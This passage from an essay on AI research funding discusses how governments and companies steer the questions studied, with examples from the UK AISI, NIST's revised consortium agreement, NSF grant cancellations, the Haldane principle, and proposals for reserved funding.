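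However, the government was not a neutral judge of whether bias mattered, because it had an interest in how much anyone studied the systems it used. In December 2024 *The Guardian* had reported on an internal assessment which found that a system the Department for Work and Pensions used to look for welfare fraud picked out people unequally according to age, disability, marital status and nationality. Nothing suggests that this finding led to AISI's new remit.

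Governments can also restrict access to models. In June 2026 the US government temporarily blocked the release of Anthropic's latest models outside the United States. UA.News also mentions a request that AISI not test leading models until its American counterpart had checked them. If AISI has to wait for that check, another government decides which models it can study in the last days before a launch.

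### Reworded agreements in the United States

The US standards agency, NIST, changed its priorities at about the same time. In 2024 it had set up a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits to work with the American AI Safety Institute. Members signed a cooperative research agreement, and in March 2025 *WIRED* reported that NIST had sent them a new version of it.

| Subject | Earlier agreement | New agreement |
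|---|---|---|
| Skills expected of members | Included AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness | Left these out |
| Bias | Encouraged work on models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth | Gave priority to "reducing ideological bias" |
| Faked content | Included tools for labelling it and tracing its origin | Left these out |
| National aims | Less prominent | Included strengthening America's global position in AI |

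A new administration had taken office in January, and voters expect a change of government to change what agencies do. Members could refuse to sign and still study fairness on their own. But NIST could not pay the members, who contributed their own staff and money, so the usual defence of such changes, that whoever pays may choose the subject, is weak here.

The wording alone does not show that any researcher changed topic. "Ideological bias" is vague enough to cover careful work on whether a model treats political views evenly, so a researcher might describe an existing project in the new terms. The agreement would then change the titles of proposals more than their contents.

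Grant cancellations have a more direct effect on what is studied. From April 2025, NSF ended hundreds of grants, many of them on diversity or misinformation, because they no longer matched its priorities. Its rules for the fairness programme had kept Amazon out of selecting projects, but they could not protect research from a change in NSF's own policy.

### Should those who pay choose the questions?

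The reply to all these complaints is that somebody has to set priorities, and that researchers remain free if they can choose their methods and report what they find. Lord Rothschild made this argument for government research in a 1971 report, writing that in applied work the customer should say what it wants and the contractor should do it if possible. Ministers also answer to voters, who can remove one for spending too much on defence but have no such power over a committee of professors who spend too much on their own specialities.

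British law makes a similar distinction. The Higher Education and Research Act 2017 requires ministers to have regard to the Haldane principle when they fund or direct UKRI. Under this principle, decisions on individual proposals are best made after an assessment of their quality and likely impact, for example by other experts. Ministers may therefore favour defence research over health research, but should not choose which defence projects to fund. Kyle's letter mostly kept to choosing a subject, which is permitted, although his comments about the institute's leaders went further.

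Researchers can do good work on a question someone else has set. *Partnering with the EPSRC funds vital defence research*, published by the government's defence laboratory, Dstl, describes a week-long event at which about 60 academics, government scientists and security officials developed ideas for using AI in national security. Two projects won funding, including a £1.25m programme led by Richard Walters of the Alan Turing Institute to help intelligence analysts decide which data to examine first. The defence side set the subject, and the researchers included work on ethics and on how analysts behave. They also had long conversations with the people who had the problem, which few academics could arrange on their own. Dstl part-funded the work, so its account is likely to be favourable.

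Freedom to choose methods and draw conclusions is not enough when the choice of question largely determines the answer. Honest scientists who followed the design of NIH's alcohol trial could not have corrected its slant. A fund that pays only for ways to make AI fairer will not receive a report on whether a particular use should stop. Subject and method are also hard to separate. NSF, for example, required computational innovation in its description of the programme's subject, but that is a condition on method.

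The argument from democracy does not apply to companies. A company may spend its own money as it likes, but it has no mandate to direct a public funder's share of a joint programme. It could reasonably suggest topics to a pooled fund publicly, as anyone else could, and the fund could then explain which ones it adopted.

If a funder announces its priorities before researchers apply, they can decide whether to take part. Changing those priorities in the second year of a five-year award breaks up teams that planned their work in good faith. Ministers will sometimes need to respond to an emergency, but they could usually do so with new money and let existing projects finish.

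Calls for proposals can also specify a problem and leave the method to applicants. A funder concerned about manipulation could ask how often AI systems lead people to act against their own interests, and let applicants propose an experiment, an analysis of company records or a new test for models. The funder would have to allow for differences in cost, because otherwise the cheapest method would usually win.

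Finally, a fund could reserve some money for questions outside its priorities. A fifth of the Alignment Project's £27m could have paid for about 12 such projects at its average grant. Some would probably have been poor, and each would have displaced a project that AISI's experts thought more urgent. But funders often follow each other, as several did when they turned away from research on bias in 2025. Without some reserved money, a subject can lose its researchers before anyone finds out whether dropping it was a mistake.
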